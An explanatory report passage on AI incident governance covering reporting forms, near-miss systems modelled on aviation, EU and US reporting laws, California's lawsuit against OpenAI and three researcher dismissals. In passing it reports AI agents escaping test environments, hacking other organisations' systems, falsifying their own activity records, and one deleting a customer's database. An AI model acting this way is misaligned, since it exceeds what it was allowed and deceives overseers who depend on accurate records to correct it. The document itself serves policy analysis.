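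FLARE-AI is an open-source form that can send one report to many recipients. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to submit as evidence. The answers determine which questions come next. A reporter must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. She can then download the report, or send it to the developers, databases and security agencies she selects. If a prompt injection worked on agents from three companies, she could write one report instead of three. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy.

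Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations and asked security researchers to use early prototypes of the form to report real flaws they had found. The researchers ran into ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options, which the designers then fixed. This shows that people can use the form, but nobody has measured whether it produces more reports or faster repairs. The form could also worsen the flood of AI-written reports, because a plausible but false report sent to 20 recipients gives 20 teams something to check. Outsiders can report only what they can see, so FLARE-AI won't reveal incidents that only the company knows about.

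The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor that finds incidents in news coverage instead. One entry, *AI-Driven Attacks Cause Massive Losses in DeFi Sector*, attributes more than $1.1 billion in losses over a year to attackers with AI tools and classifies this as harm that AI has already caused. But nobody knows how many of the thieves used AI. The monitor labels both the summary and the classification as AI-generated, but a researcher who simply counted entries would count this one as a confirmed incident.

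*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the organizations collecting reports don't agree on what an incident is. The AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. There is also no agreed way to count incidents. If one weakness leaks data from agents at 50 businesses, one database might record a single incident and another might record 50. The paper also found that AI has no widely used system for collecting near misses, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely.

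### Near misses

Aviation is the best-known example. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided the same accident. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

In 1976 the United States started the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for and NASA runs. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which can't fine them or take away their licenses. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it learns. The FAA can punish them, but it agrees not to use the reports for enforcement. Someone who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA finds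 out some other way. The protection doesn't cover aircraft accidents or crimes.

This system collects near misses, which DeFi post-mortems and the Agent Incident Registry mostly lack. Other companies can learn as much from a near miss as from a failure that harms someone.

People inside AI companies would be valuable sources. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study by Yan and colleagues (2025), which found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. But while a pilot who reports an incident mainly needs protection from the regulator, an engineer at an AI company may have more to fear from her employer.

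Anonymity is also harder to provide. NASA can hide one flight among thousands of similar ones, but only a handful of companies test the most advanced models, so a detailed report could easily identify its source. The collector could wait to publish until it has several similar reports, or publish only the cause and the remedy. The problem is smaller for ordinary business agents, because many companies run similar ones.

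Few governments have anything comparable. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them, so at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### What companies must report

Existing laws require some reports to governments, but none of the rules below makes a company publish its report.

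| Rules | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | the provider, to a national authority | death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | not routinely |
| EU code of practice, most powerful general-purpose models | developers that signed, to the EU's AI Office | similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach, otherwise 2 to 15 | not routinely |
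| California's SB 53 | developers of frontier models, to the state's emergency office | "critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | only anonymized yearly totals, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | developers of frontier models, to the state | California's definition | 72 hours | not routinely |

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code, which companies join voluntarily, adds specific deadlines.

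SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident. Two involve death or injury, either after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights or after a developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in a test designed to produce it.

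KQED reported that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, because the law covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm and excludes this kind of safety test. That summary omits the law's deception category. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive it, and some agents falsified parts of their own activity records. California could argue that this was reportable. OpenAI could reply that the falsifications were small, and that the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If that reply is right, SB 53 didn't require any report to include the best-documented agent failure so far.

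Most of the other agent incidents would fall even further below these thresholds. The Copilot email flaw had no documented victim, and the database that Replit's agent deleted belonged to a single customer. But California requires hacked companies to disclose certain data breaches, so a company hacked by an agent may have to disclose the breach even when the agent's developer doesn't have to.

### California's lawsuit

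State officials have used other laws to demand information. The Iowa Attorney General announced on August 3 that 15 states wanted answers about the break-in (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena three weeks later. California served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without proper oversight. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during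 testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Many of the other 50 or so may have been near misses, but outsiders can't check. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI had not yet commented on the suit when *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) came out. The company had said earlier that it was isolating its tests better and adding monitoring. It had also published a technical report and let outside investigators in, which is more than any law clearly required. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

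California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000. If a court instead counted one violation for each person who saw a misleading statement, and a million people saw it, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and binding orders to change OpenAI's practices. A company's lawyers can't easily predict what an honest disclosure would cost, so they have a reason to advise against it.

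The European Commission may also act. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If the exemption doesn't apply, a fine could reach 3% of a company's global turnover.

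The two developers that had disclosed escapes by July are also the two facing a possible EU investigation. Their agents also broke into other organizations' systems, and Hugging Face would have exposed one break-in anyway, so the investigation may not be a punishment for candor. California's case also depends partly on what OpenAI left out of its disclosure. A cautious lawyer at another company could conclude that the company should either disclose everything or not disclose at all.

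### Three dismissals

Employees face a similar choice but have far less money. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

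The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which had helped investigate the July break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

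Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason, since evaluators handle information that could help attackers or competitors. Even if it did, other employees might now hesitate to tell an evaluator about a problem. SB 53 bars retaliation against certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers inside the company, but it doesn't give the same protection to someone who reports them to an outside evaluator such as METR.

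### What protection would cost

Full immunity for any company that reports an incident would be too generous. Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and replace stolen credentials, and it should still be able to claim those costs from OpenAI even if OpenAI reports the incident. Immunity would also weaken a company's reason to prevent the next incident.

A narrower rule, closer to aviation's, could protect only prompt reports of near misses. Regulators could not use the report itself as evidence, but they could use company logs they obtained another way. The protection would not apply if the company had acted deliberately or if anyone outside it had been harmed. The same law could let employees report to the collector and could forbid their employer from punishing them for it.

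California would give up about $265,000 in penalties for the 53 or so undisclosed incidents, counting one violation per incident. That is a low price for learning about them, even if every one would have qualified. The state would lose more by giving up the threat of a lawsuit, which can force a company to change how it runs its tests. Companies might also report hundreds of trivial events to protect themselves, so the collector would need enough staff to find the important ones.

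In the earlier example, the company with a 10% chance of exposure would report voluntarily only if doing so cost less than $10 million. A confidential report could plausibly meet that condition, but a public one probably couldn't, because much of the $50 million cost of an announcement comes from publicity and lawsuits. That favors having a neutral body like NASA collect reports of near misses. Regulators would receive reports of incidents that harm outsiders and publish at least the cause and the remedy. Customers would still need a direct warning whenever they had something to check or switch off.
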